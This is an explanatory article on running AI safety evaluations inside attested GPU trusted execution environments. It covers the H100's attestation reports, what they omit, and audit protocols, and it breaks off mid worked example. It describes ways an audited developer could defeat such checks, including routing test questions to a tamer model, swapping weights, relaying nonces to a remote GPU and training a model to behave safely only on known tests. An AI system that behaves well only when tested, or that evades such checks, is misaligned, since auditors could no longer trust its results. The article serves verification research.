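# Attested AI safety evaluations inside GPU trusted execution environments

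## What an attested evaluation is meant to prove

An attested AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI model that runs in a protected part of a computer, where the hardware signs a record of what ran. Safety evaluations give a model prompts or tasks and score its behaviour, for example how often it helps with something it ought to refuse. AI companies have largely run these tests on themselves and published the scores. Attestation, a technique from computer security, could let outsiders check a signature instead of relying on the company's word. The hardware is mostly NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for running large AI models, and the chips that followed it. NVIDIA gave the H100 its security features to protect the customers of cloud companies, and much of the difficulty of attesting evaluations comes from using those features for a different purpose.

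Suppose a developer reports that its model gave prohibited help on 2% of 500 test prompts, or ten bad answers. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an engineer left out the prompts on which the model usually fails, loosened the scoring rule so that another ten bad answers passed as refusals, sent the prompts to a more cautious model than the one on sale, or loaded the wrong version by mistake. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports toxic output in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases when the same compressed version of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, was given 500 prompts from a toxicity benchmark on three machine set-ups. The paper attributes such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A developer free to choose among three honest runs could have published the lowest figure. Something similar has happened with rankings. *Double Blind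 Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one leading lab tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer.

An outside evaluator can test the public model independently, but such testing covers only known threat patterns, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out. It also cannot confirm that the service is running the expected checkpoint (a particular saved version of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model). The evaluator has to send the test questions to the developer in plain text, and they may end up in later training. The evaluator could instead ask for the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading developer's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

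Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The six had signed an accord with the White House on 29 September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules,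 but the objection seems fair. None of the commitments Stan lists covers how an auditor would check a developer's figures, and an auditor who receives only a spreadsheet with "2%" in it can't verify that figure any better than anyone else.

### Four things to prove

A developer who reports that "our model gave prohibited help in 2% of tests" is making four claims: that a specific harness ran, that it used specific data, that it tested a specific model, and that it produced this result.

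The evaluation harness is the code, prompt templates, settings and scoring rules that turn a model's answers into a result. The data are the test questions. The model means the weights together with the settings that affect its answers, such as how much randomness it uses. The result has to be the number the run produced, not one somebody typed in later. An attestation has to cover all four to show what a reported score of 2% refers to. If it leaves out the model or the data, the score could be a true one for a different model or an easier test.

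Schnabl and colleagues write the whole claim as a single object,

$$A_{M,\,AC,\,AD \to R}$$

where $A$ is a signed statement that ties the model $M$, the audit code $AC$ and the audit dataset $AD$ to the result $R$. They treat code and data together as "the audit". It is worth keeping the two apart, because an evaluator may be happy to publish the harness and still want to hide the questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets a similar goal for a proposed kind of chip: proof that an evaluation ran against the relevant model, without disclosure of the model's details.

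A cryptographic hash makes this possible without disclosure. It is a short fingerprint that a computer can calculate from a file of any size. Changing one weight in the model changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. By publishing the hash of the weights before the test, the developer commits to a specific model without revealing anything useful about it. The evaluator can commit to the questions in the same way.

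Commitments fix which files should run, but showing which files did run requires somebody to vouch for the run, usually with a digital signature. This is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the developer signed the 2% figure, that would prove only that the developer stands by it, so the signature has to come from something the developer cannot make sign a falsehood.

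### How hardware vouches for a run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs code in hardware-enforced isolation from the machine's owner. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The processor encrypts everything the TEE holds in memory, using a key it creates when the TEE starts and destroys when the TEE stops. For AI work, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. The owner of the physical machine can switch the CVM off but is not supposed to be able to look inside it or change what it is doing.

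In the developer's case, then, the harness, the questions and the weights all go into a CVM. As the CVM starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. Each of these hashes is a measurement, and the hardware records them in registers that later software cannot quietly rewrite. The processor then produces an attestation report, a list of the measurements with a signature from its attestation key. That key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates to show that the key belongs to a genuine chip. (The GPU issues a report of its own, with different contents.)

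The verifier is the person or service that checks the report, which here might be the auditor. The verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed report must include. Otherwise, the developer could replay an old report from a machine that has since changed. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and compares each measurement with its reference value, the hash that the untampered version of that component should have.

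Nothing described so far includes the 2% score. It enters the report through a field for data supplied by the software inside the trusted execution environment. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the measured software hashes the model, the audit code and the dataset, runs the test, and submits the hashes and the result to be signed, which produces an evaluation certificate. The 2% is only as reliable as the measured software, because the hardware signs whatever that software puts in the field.

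The proof therefore holds only if all the hardware and software in the trusted computing base behaves correctly. Trask and colleagues include the firmware, the operating system kernel, the start-up system, the container software and the application itself, and a flaw in any one of them can invalidate the proof. In one of their examples, someone leaves remote login switched on inside the TEE. An administrator can then log in and alter the code after the report has gone out, and the report will still look valid. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed-source, so the verifier has to trust AMD or Intel for them.

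TEEs reached GPUs late. Early versions such as Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone had little memory and, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), required purpose-built software. AMD's SEV, from 2016, and later Intel's TDX protected whole virtual machines, so ordinary programs could run unchanged, but they still covered only the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the research on GPUs from Graviton in 2018 through HIX in 2019. Graviton required changes to the GPU's command processor, and its designers could test it only in emulation. HIX changed the connection between CPU and GPU but left that connection open to hardware attack. NVIDIA, which could alter its own chips, then released the first commercial version with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100; *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA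 Hopper GPUs* (2024) dates this to 2023. The H100 has to work with a CVM on the CPU beside it. GPU support matters a great deal for evaluations because Schnabl and colleagues, who ran their prototype on CPUs, found CPU inference about a hundred times slower than inference on a GPU.

### The audited party as adversary

Chip makers designed TEEs for a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company and does not entirely trust it. The company might read the customer's data, or it might pretend to run the customer's program and send back made-up results. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company can still cheat when a TEE is used, but only by colluding with the chip maker, so a customer who finds that unlikely can rely on the result. It helps that the customer usually chose the software and knows what its measurement should be, and that the cloud company has little to gain from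 falsifying a stranger's computation.

In a safety evaluation, the company under test may own the computer the test runs on, and it has a great deal to gain from a good score. In Trask and colleagues' trial, which tested a Google model, Google also ran the cloud that hosted the model and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's signing and verification services increases the trust that others must place in Google. The chip maker may also be the company under test. Nvidia is one of the six companies that have promised to hire an auditor, and in an attested test of its own models, it would also be vouching for the GPU.

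The audited party may also have written much of the software. Gloria Z distinguishes a user who wants to know that their own code is running unaltered on somebody else's machine from one who must also judge somebody else's code. A TEE addresses the first concern but does much less for the second, because a report can give an accurate measurement of a program that cheats. For example, the developer's code for running the model could recognise test questions and send them to a tamer model, and every measurement might still match its reference value.

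A developer's physical access to the GPU is another concern. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out for the H100, the attacker can control the host's operating system and boot firmware, watch and tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, reflash the GPU's firmware, and pull the card out of its slot. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside, because they consider these difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable if the attacker is a rogue technician at a cloud company, but less reasonable if the attacker is a developer with thousands of chips, who can afford to ruin a few.

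Opinions differ on how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers among their adversaries and rely on isolation and memory encryption to stop them. Gloria Z is more doubtful. Cameras and locked cages keep most people away from the hardware in an ordinary data centre, but under an international treaty the audited party controls access to the hardware, so extracting secret keys from it becomes one of the easier ways to cheat. A company facing a commercial auditor falls between a cloud provider tempted to cut corners and a state hiding a weapons programme. Excluding physical attacks seems hard to defend in advance for such a company, since it owns the machines and its products depend on the score.

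The threat model also excludes availability, since whoever controls the host can always shut it down. This is a nuisance for a cloud customer, but a developer whose model is being evaluated could stop a run that is going badly and start another, and the certificate from the completed run would still be genuine.

### Confidentiality and integrity

A TEE offers two kinds of protection, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that the host cannot read what is in memory. For integrity, the TEE keeps a measurement that others can check. Trask and colleagues call much the same two protections "privacy" and "veracity". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* divides integrity further into data integrity and code integrity. In an evaluation, confidentiality means that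 the weights and test questions stay secret, and integrity means that the reported run is the one that happened.

An evaluation certificate needs integrity. Suppose a certificate reports that a model gave prohibited help in 2% of cases. If a thief copied the model's weights out of the TEE halfway through the test, the theft would badly harm the developer, but the certificate would still be true. If the developer instead got hold of an attestation key and signed a report for a run that never took place, the 2% figure would be worthless even though the weights and questions were still secret.

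Confidentiality serves a different purpose, which is to make both parties willing to take part. A developer will not send its weights to a machine where the evaluator could copy them, and an evaluator with private questions has the same worry about the developer. A test in which neither sees the other's secret is called a double-blind evaluation. Keeping the questions secret also makes the score more informative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to behave safely only on those tasks. All four parts of that model's certificate would be accurate, but they would tell the reader very little about how the model behaves on other tasks.

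Confidentiality also depends on integrity more than integrity depends on confidentiality. Gloria Z argues that there is no privacy without integrity, because a program that copies its data to another server destroys confidentiality without breaking any encryption. One therefore has to know which program is running before sending it secrets. Integrity can survive the leak of any secret except the attestation key.

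Making a certificate harder to forge can make the model weights and audit questions easier to steal. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader of the certificate can rely on whichever maker they trust. To fool a given reader, a forger would then have to break the TEE that reader relies on, but a thief could break any one of the TEEs, since each holds a copy of the weights and questions.

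## What an NVIDIA H100 attestation report measures

An evaluation on an H100 involves two attestation reports, one from the CPU covering the confidential virtual machine and one from the GPU covering the GPU itself. A valid GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip started in confidential-computing mode with firmware that NVIDIA recognises. It contains no hash of the model, the harness or the test questions, so a developer could attach an equally valid GPU report to an honest run or a rigged one.

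NVIDIA has published little about how the H100 produces its attestation report, and most of the firmware involved is closed. The fullest outside account comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who had to infer much of the process from what they could observe externally.

### How the researchers got their evidence

Gu and colleagues added logging code to two open-source drivers that operate the GPU from inside the CVM: NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver and the driver that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. They recorded which of the GPU's internal processors each request went to. CUDA, the software through which programs run on NVIDIA GPUs, is closed source, so they loaded modified libraries in front of it to observe the calls passing through. They also intercepted functions in nvTrust, NVIDIA's open-source attestation tools, to extract attestation reports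 and certificates. They then compared these observations with three NVIDIA patents, which are more detailed than the white papers but worded broadly enough to cover many possible designs.

The test machine had two AMD server processors and eight H100s, and the team assigned a single GPU to a CVM. They tried two CVMs with different operating systems and driver versions (550.54.15 and 570.86.15).

The researchers captured what crosses between the CVM and the GPU, so their evidence about it is firm. Their evidence about events inside the GPU is weaker, because they had to infer what each processor does from its messages and from the patents. The paper mostly labels these inferences as such, and a few of them matter for evaluations.

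### From reset to a working secure GPU

The host machine's administrator turns on confidential-computing mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The change takes effect at the next reset. That reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it, according to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

Three small processors inside the GPU then start in a fixed order: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip starts before them and checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's read-only boot code also checks that firmware.

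Once the FSP is running, the driver in the CVM sends it the memory address of the GSP's first-stage firmware, together with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the GSP. The first-stage firmware then fetches and checks a larger program, the resource manager, which handles the GPU's initialisation and resources from then on. Both pieces of GSP firmware come with the driver, so updating the driver also updates part of what runs inside the GPU. Finally, the GSP verifies and starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe that step, so they suppose it resembles the earlier ones.

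These signature checks, known as secure boot, block any firmware that NVIDIA did not sign. A verifier still needs the measurements to determine which signed version is running, because an old version may have flaws that NVIDIA has since fixed.

Before the resource manager starts, the driver and the GSP set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side computes the same secret number without sending it over the connection. Every key that later protects traffic between the CVM and the GPU derives from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's protected memory. The keys protect bulk data such as model weights, but the researchers found that some control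 information still crosses unencrypted.

According to Nertney, the GPU will not set up a new session until another reset has wiped it. If the host reassigned the GPU to a different virtual machine during an evaluation, the new machine would get an empty GPU, without the model the evaluator had loaded.

### The firewall and the register scan

Normally, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings. This access goes through a range of addresses on PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, and the administrator can reach the GPU's memory in a similar way. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the memory and from most registers, but leaves a few open so the host can still manage the card.

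NVIDIA does not document what most of its registers do, so Gu and colleagues counted how many the host can still read in confidential mode. They wrote a program that acts as a hostile host and reads the entire 16-megabyte register window in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. They ran it on one H100 in normal mode and on another in confidential mode.

| What the read returned | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
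|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In confidential mode, the firewall reduces the number of non-zero values from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, so it hides more than 99% of what was visible in normal mode. The 99.78% is not the share of registers hidden, because more than 90% of the addresses returned only zeros or errors in normal mode as well. The firewall also returns zero for most addresses that give an error in normal mode, which makes it hard for an attacker to tell a hidden register from an unused address.

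The remaining 1,042 fields are a small exposure, but nobody outside NVIDIA can say how much they matter. One register that the host can still read shows how far the GPU has got in writing its records of memory faults. Only a limited number of other fields appear in NVIDIA's open code. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why the host needs them. To change an evaluation's result, a host would probably have to write to a register, but their scan does not test whether any of the 1,042 fields accept writes.

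### The keys behind the signature

When NVIDIA manufactures an H100, it permanently burns a unique private identity key into fuses on the chip. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all its copies of the private key during manufacturing. Gu and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's patents as giving SEC2 sole access to the private key. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, also use a fused key, which NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes as "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system".

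The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at each full reset from the identity key and measurements of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and this one includes an identifier for the firmware. Changing the firmware changes the attestation key, so a chip running altered firmware should not be able to sign with the key that belongs to the proper version.

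The derivation is deterministic, so the same chip with the same firmware derives the same attestation key every time it restarts. Someone who had extracted the key could therefore keep forging reports with it after a restart.

A verifier who has never seen a particular GPU can connect its attestation key to NVIDIA through a chain of five certificates, which Gu and colleagues extracted. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier must already have, followed by two intermediate certificates, the certificate for the chip's identity key, and the certificate for the attestation key. Each certificate's holder signs the next one. Gu and colleagues also used the chain to check their account of the boot order.

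### The report, field by field

The report is a standard SPDM message. NVIDIA uses the measurement response from version 1.1 of the standard, and Google Cloud defines its field for the GPU's raw report as an SPDM request and response. The main parts are these:

| Part | What it contains | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The fresh random number from the verifier | Confirms that the report is not an old one |
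| 64 measurement records | An index, a type, a size and a value for each | Compares the values with NVIDIA's reference values |
| Identification block | The driver version and the VBIOS version | Finds the right set of reference values |
| Signature | A number computed with the attestation key | Checks it against the certificate chain |

The VBIOS is the firmware, stored on the card, that the GPU needs to start. The GPU keeps its 64 measurements in dedicated hardware slots. Firmware can add to a slot but cannot overwrite it, because the hardware combines each new measurement with the slot's old value and stores the result. Firmware that misbehaves late in start-up therefore cannot erase the record of what happened earlier.

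The 64 records cover firmware, some security-critical registers, and evidence that the GPU has finished configuring itself for confidential mode. They also include security events, errors and certain choices by the user. They do not cover every register or all of the memory, because those values are so numerous and change so often that NVIDIA could not realistically produce reference values for them. NVIDIA also cannot publish one correct value for a user's choice, so a verifier has to judge those entries separately.

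The records also include physical details of the chip. NVIDIA began repairing faulty memory on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses that permanently disable the bad channels. This changes the measurements, so genuine GPUs could fail attestation with drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12. NVIDIA issued an advisory about these failures and states that they are not a security vulnerability. If a developer attributes a failed check to a memory repair, an auditor would still need to find out which record failed before accepting that explanation.

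In the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum describes compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and finding that the check against NVIDIA's reference values still passed. The user had expected the attestation report to include a hash of the driver, as others might, since the report gives a driver version and NVIDIA publishes reference values under the heading of the driver.

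The reply in the thread explains that the driver carries firmware for the GPU's internal processors and loads it at start-up. The GPU measures that firmware, along with the VBIOS and the fuses, and signs the result. The driver runs on the CPU, inside the CVM, and "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly". The user concludes that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, perhaps with Linux tools that check files against known hashes.

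This is one user's experiment, but it fits the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, in which the GSP's firmware arrives with the driver. The result matters for an evaluation because the driver negotiates the session keys and passes work to the GPU. A developer who altered the driver could in principle read the weights and questions or interfere with the commands, and the GPU report would still look correct. An evaluator has to check the CVM's measurements to rule that out.

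### How a verifier checks the report

NVIDIA offers a remote verification service and software that runs the checks locally. Nertney describes the remote version in 30 steps, many of which handle requests and errors. The verifier mainly checks that the signature is genuine, that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates, and that the measurements match the values NVIDIA expects.

Attestation starts with a nonce of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in its signed report. The verification service stores each nonce for 24 hours, and a server that has already processed a nonce rejects a second request that reuses it for the same GPU. The service then checks that the certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root and uses the attestation key's certificate to verify the report's signature. It also compares the firmware identifier in that certificate with the one in the report.

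NVIDIA can revoke a certificate, and a report that depends on a revoked certificate should fail verification. The verifier looks up each certificate's status through an online service, so the check depends on NVIDIA's servers. Nertney notes that a verifier can work offline but may then use outdated revocation data.

The service then uses the GPU model and version numbers in the report to fetch the reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Each VBIOS release and each driver release has its own manifest, because the two come out on separate schedules. The verifier checks each manifest's signature and certificates before using it, and confirms that the two manifests do not cover the same record. Finally, it compares the measurements in the report with the values in the manifests.

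Nertney's process includes a policy step in which the verifier can accept a GPU despite some mismatched measurements if the verifier knows why they differ. This is sensible for a company running its own machines, particularly after something like the memory repairs. In an evaluation, the developer should not write the policy. An auditor who receives only an overall "pass" would need to know which mismatches the policy allows.

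The output is a signed list of claims, each giving the result of a check or a fact about the GPU. An evaluator should separately check the claim that shows whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on. The H100 has a development mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters, which programmers use to find bottlenecks. Nertney warns that an observer could use those counters to infer what the GPU is doing, which is mainly a threat to confidentiality.

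### What the report leaves out

The H100's report does not measure the model's weights, the programs that run on the GPU, the prompts or the evaluation harness.

NVIDIA's list of claims indicates that an H100 attestation report cannot identify the process, container or model that was running at a given time. A user asked about this on NVIDIA's forum, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims about an individual GPU. They cover the certificates, the signature, the nonce, the reference manifests, the driver and VBIOS versions, the GPU's hardware model and identity, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None of them identifies an AI model, a GPU program, a prompt or a test.

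NVIDIA's overview of attestation describes the process in similarly limited terms, as proof that the hardware "is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". Its template for people setting up secure systems, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, also separates the GPU from the CVM's software. Users record the GPUs' type, number, firmware, mode and connections in one row. The row for the CVM's software covers the inference server, which runs the model, and a hash of the whole CVM image.

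NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up, before the CVM receives any secrets. If the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the checks succeed, the GPU signs its report before it receives the weights, so the report cannot measure them. A verifier could request another report later, with a new nonce, but it would contain the same kinds of measurement.

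The encryption between the CVM and the GPU shows that the weights arrived unaltered, but not which model they belong to. The CVM attaches an authentication tag to the encrypted weights, and the GPU rejects them if anyone has altered them on the way. If the CVM sent the weights of a safer model instead, the GPU would accept those too, and its report would not reveal the substitution.

Some companies that sell confidential AI services say the report covers more than this. Phala's *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) states that the GPU's report includes "cryptographic hashes of the loaded model code or CUDA kernel binaries". CUDA kernels are the programs that carry out a model's calculations on the GPU. If Phala were right, an evaluator could learn a good deal about the tested model from the GPU's report alone.

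The available evidence, however, suggests that the report does not cover model code or kernels. Phala's post refers readers to NVIDIA's technical blog, but NVIDIA's post on the H100's security features mentions only a "cryptographically signed set of measurements". In *nvidia hopper h100*, Edgeless Systems, another company in the field, says the GPU hashes its firmware during boot. Gu and colleagues, who extracted reports, describe no record for model code or kernels.

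Phala's description also has a practical problem. NVIDIA prepares its reference values when it releases a driver or a VBIOS, so it can't include hashes for a kernel that a developer writes later or a model it has never seen. If the GPU put such hashes among the measurements that a verifier compares with the manifests, every customer with their own software would fail attestation. NVIDIA could in theory keep the hashes in a record that it leaves out of the manifests, but neither its white paper nor its list of claims mentions one.

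Phala's wider system may still identify the model, because the same post describes a CPU report that covers the application code or container image. Attributing that identification to the GPU report is a mistake, and it would matter to an auditor who checked only the GPU report and believed it established which model ran.

### What NVIDIA has not documented

NVIDIA's manifests for the GPU label the records "Measurement_1", "Measurement_2" and so on, without indicating which firmware or setting each one covers. NVIDIA provides more detail for its network cards. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table for the ConnectX-8 card in which record 1 is a version number, record 2 is a hash of firmware and record 3 is a hash of the firmware's configuration. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* contains a newer version of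 the table. A similar table for the H100 would help an auditor decide whether a mismatch came from a repaired memory channel or a more serious problem.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* still refers readers to the H100 white paper for the format of the GPU's evidence. Nertney wrote that paper for the early-access release in July 2023 and warned that early software versions may not support everything the paper describes.

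It is also unclear which processor produces the report. Two NVIDIA speakers at the company's 2023 GTC conference said it was the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents say it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is true for a customer who already trusts everything NVIDIA put on the chip, but someone estimating how hard it would be to forge a report would want to know which processor to examine. If the patents are right, it is SEC2, and Gu and colleagues could not find out how NVIDIA installs or updates SEC2's firmware.

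## How a protocol ties harness, model and result together

The GPU's report identifies neither the model nor the harness, so an attested evaluation has to identify both from the CPU side. The weights and test prompts pass through the confidential virtual machine (CVM) on their way to the GPU, so software in the CVM can hash them. The CPU's report shows which software did the hashing and has a field where that software can put the hashes.

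### What fits in the CPU's report

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, lists the fields a verifier should check in a report from an Intel TDX machine. CENSUS tested such machines with H100s on Google Cloud.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | A measurement of Intel's own TDX module, which isolates the CVM |
| MRTD | A measurement of the CVM's initial contents |
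| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Measurements that software adds during start-up and afterwards |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the CVM can fill with anything |

MRTD is the launch measurement. Intel's module computes it while creating the CVM, before any of the CVM's own code runs. It typically covers only the CVM's firmware, so the operating system and the programs above it have to go into the four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). Software can add to these registers but cannot reset them, much like the GPU's measurement slots. Each addition hashes the old value together with the new measurement $m$:

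$$\text{RTMR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{RTMR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

A runtime register contains only what software adds to it. In CENSUS's tests, RTMR2 stayed at zero because the machine started its kernel without the intermediate boot program that normally uses that register.

The attestation report can cover a harness in two ways. If the harness is part of the CVM's disk image and the start-up process measures that image, a runtime register will hold a measurement that covers the harness. If the auditor uploads the harness later, software already running in the CVM can hash it and put the hash in REPORTDATA. Uploading also suits model weights, which are large and which the developer won't want in an image that others can inspect.

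REPORTDATA has room for only two 32-byte hashes, but an evaluation needs at least four (harness, data, model and result) plus a nonce. The software can list them all in a certificate and put the certificate's hash in REPORTDATA.

### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

Composite attestation means checking the CPU's and GPU's reports together. In Intel's Trust Authority service (Intel, 2026), a program in the CVM collects the two reports separately and sends both to Intel. Intel verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns a single signed token with both sets of results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can also check a GPU alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution, because trust in the GPU depends on the CVM. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines,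 likewise treats the CPU as the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to each machine's combined report.

Two valid reports in one token don't show that the GPU is attached to the CVM. Intel notes that the GPU's server can be local or remote. A developer could in principle run the test on an ordinary GPU, where it can tamper with the calculation, and forward the auditor's nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere. That H100's report would have a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

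The encrypted session between the CVM and the GPU is meant to rule this out. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built *PAL*M*, an attestation system for large models, on Intel TDX and an H100. They include the GPU's report in the evidence for any task that uses the GPU, and rely on the session's key exchange to tie all later data from the CVM to the GPU that produced the report. They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a simplified model of a protocol for possible attacks.

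Their formal model, however, leaves out the case where the host reassigns the GPU, and treats the CVM and GPU as one trusted unit. They justify this by assuming that the key exchange happens before the CVM launches. This seems to conflict with the account by Gu and colleagues, in which the driver inside the CVM takes part in the exchange, so the CVM must already be running. The binding between the CVM and GPU may well hold in practice, but they assume it in their proof.

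An evaluator therefore depends on the CVM's software to check the GPU before using it. CENSUS found that after each reboot, the GPU would not accept work until the CVM switched it to a "ready" state. The attestation report does not record that state, so only the CVM's measurements can show that its start-up software checks the GPU's report before making the switch.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for composite results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is still a draft, and its authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. One optional field records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". An evaluator should insist on "true". Another field gives the purpose of the GPU's report, so that nobody can present a routine infrastructure check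 as evidence about a confidential workload.

The draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This assumption is awkward for large models, which often run across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts NVLink traffic, so the assumption may not last.

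### The Attestable Audits protocols

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The design has six security goals:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The attestation ties the results to an approved version of the audit |
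| Confidentiality | The weights and the audit data stay secret |
| Transparency | The parties publish hashes of the TEE's software image, the model and the audit, with build steps that others can check |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session survives into the next |
| Output verifiability | A user can confirm that a response came from the audited model |

The last goal goes beyond the evaluation itself. Without it, a developer could have one model audited and sell access to another.

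One protocol prepares the model, a second audits it and a third serves it to users. Each starts with a fresh TEE, which creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation report containing the public key. Anyone with a secret to send first checks the report's measurements and signature, then encrypts the secret so that only this TEE can read it. If the public key were not in the report, the host could substitute its own key and read the secret.

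The optional preparation protocol makes a quantised copy of the model, which needs less memory because it stores each weight with fewer bits.

1. The developer checks the TEE's report and sends the encrypted model.
2. The TEE decrypts the model, makes the quantised copy, and hashes both versions.
3. The TEE has a report containing both hashes signed, returns the encrypted copy to the developer, and publishes the report in a transparency log, a public record meant to make later changes detectable.

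The audit protocol uses a new TEE.

1. The developer checks its report and sends the encrypted model.
2. The auditor checks the same report and sends the encrypted audit code and test data.
3. The TEE runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the system. The audit code outputs a single combined result.
4. The TEE hashes the model and the audit, publishes the result and a signed report in the log, and shuts down.

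The serving protocol links that result to what users later receive.

1. Another new TEE downloads the earlier reports from the log and includes them, with its public key, in its own first report.
2. The developer checks this report and sends the encrypted model. The TEE hashes the model and shuts down if the hash does not match the attested one.
3. The user checks the report and sends an encrypted prompt.
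4. The TEE runs the model and returns the response, with a signed report that links the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation in their audit protocol binds the result, and their notation includes it, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, then publishes the result separately. This is probably a slip, but if someone implemented the pseudocode literally, the result could be changed without invalidating the signature. The protocols also omit protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge a real system would need.

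### A worked example

The sizes, digests and scores in this example are invented, and the four-character digests are much shorter than real ones. A developer has a 140 GB model, stored as 28 files (shards) of 5 GB each. The developer hashes each shard, the model's configuration file and its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The developer then hashes the ordered list of these 30 hashes to get one root for the whole model.

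| Item | What it covers | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 28 shards, configuration file and tokenizer | 7c1e |
| Harness | Code, prompt templates, sampling settings and scoring rules | b204 |
| Data | 500 test questions, in order | 5fa9 |

The developer and the auditor fix these three digests before the test. The run then goes as follows:

1. The auditor sends a nonce, e833.
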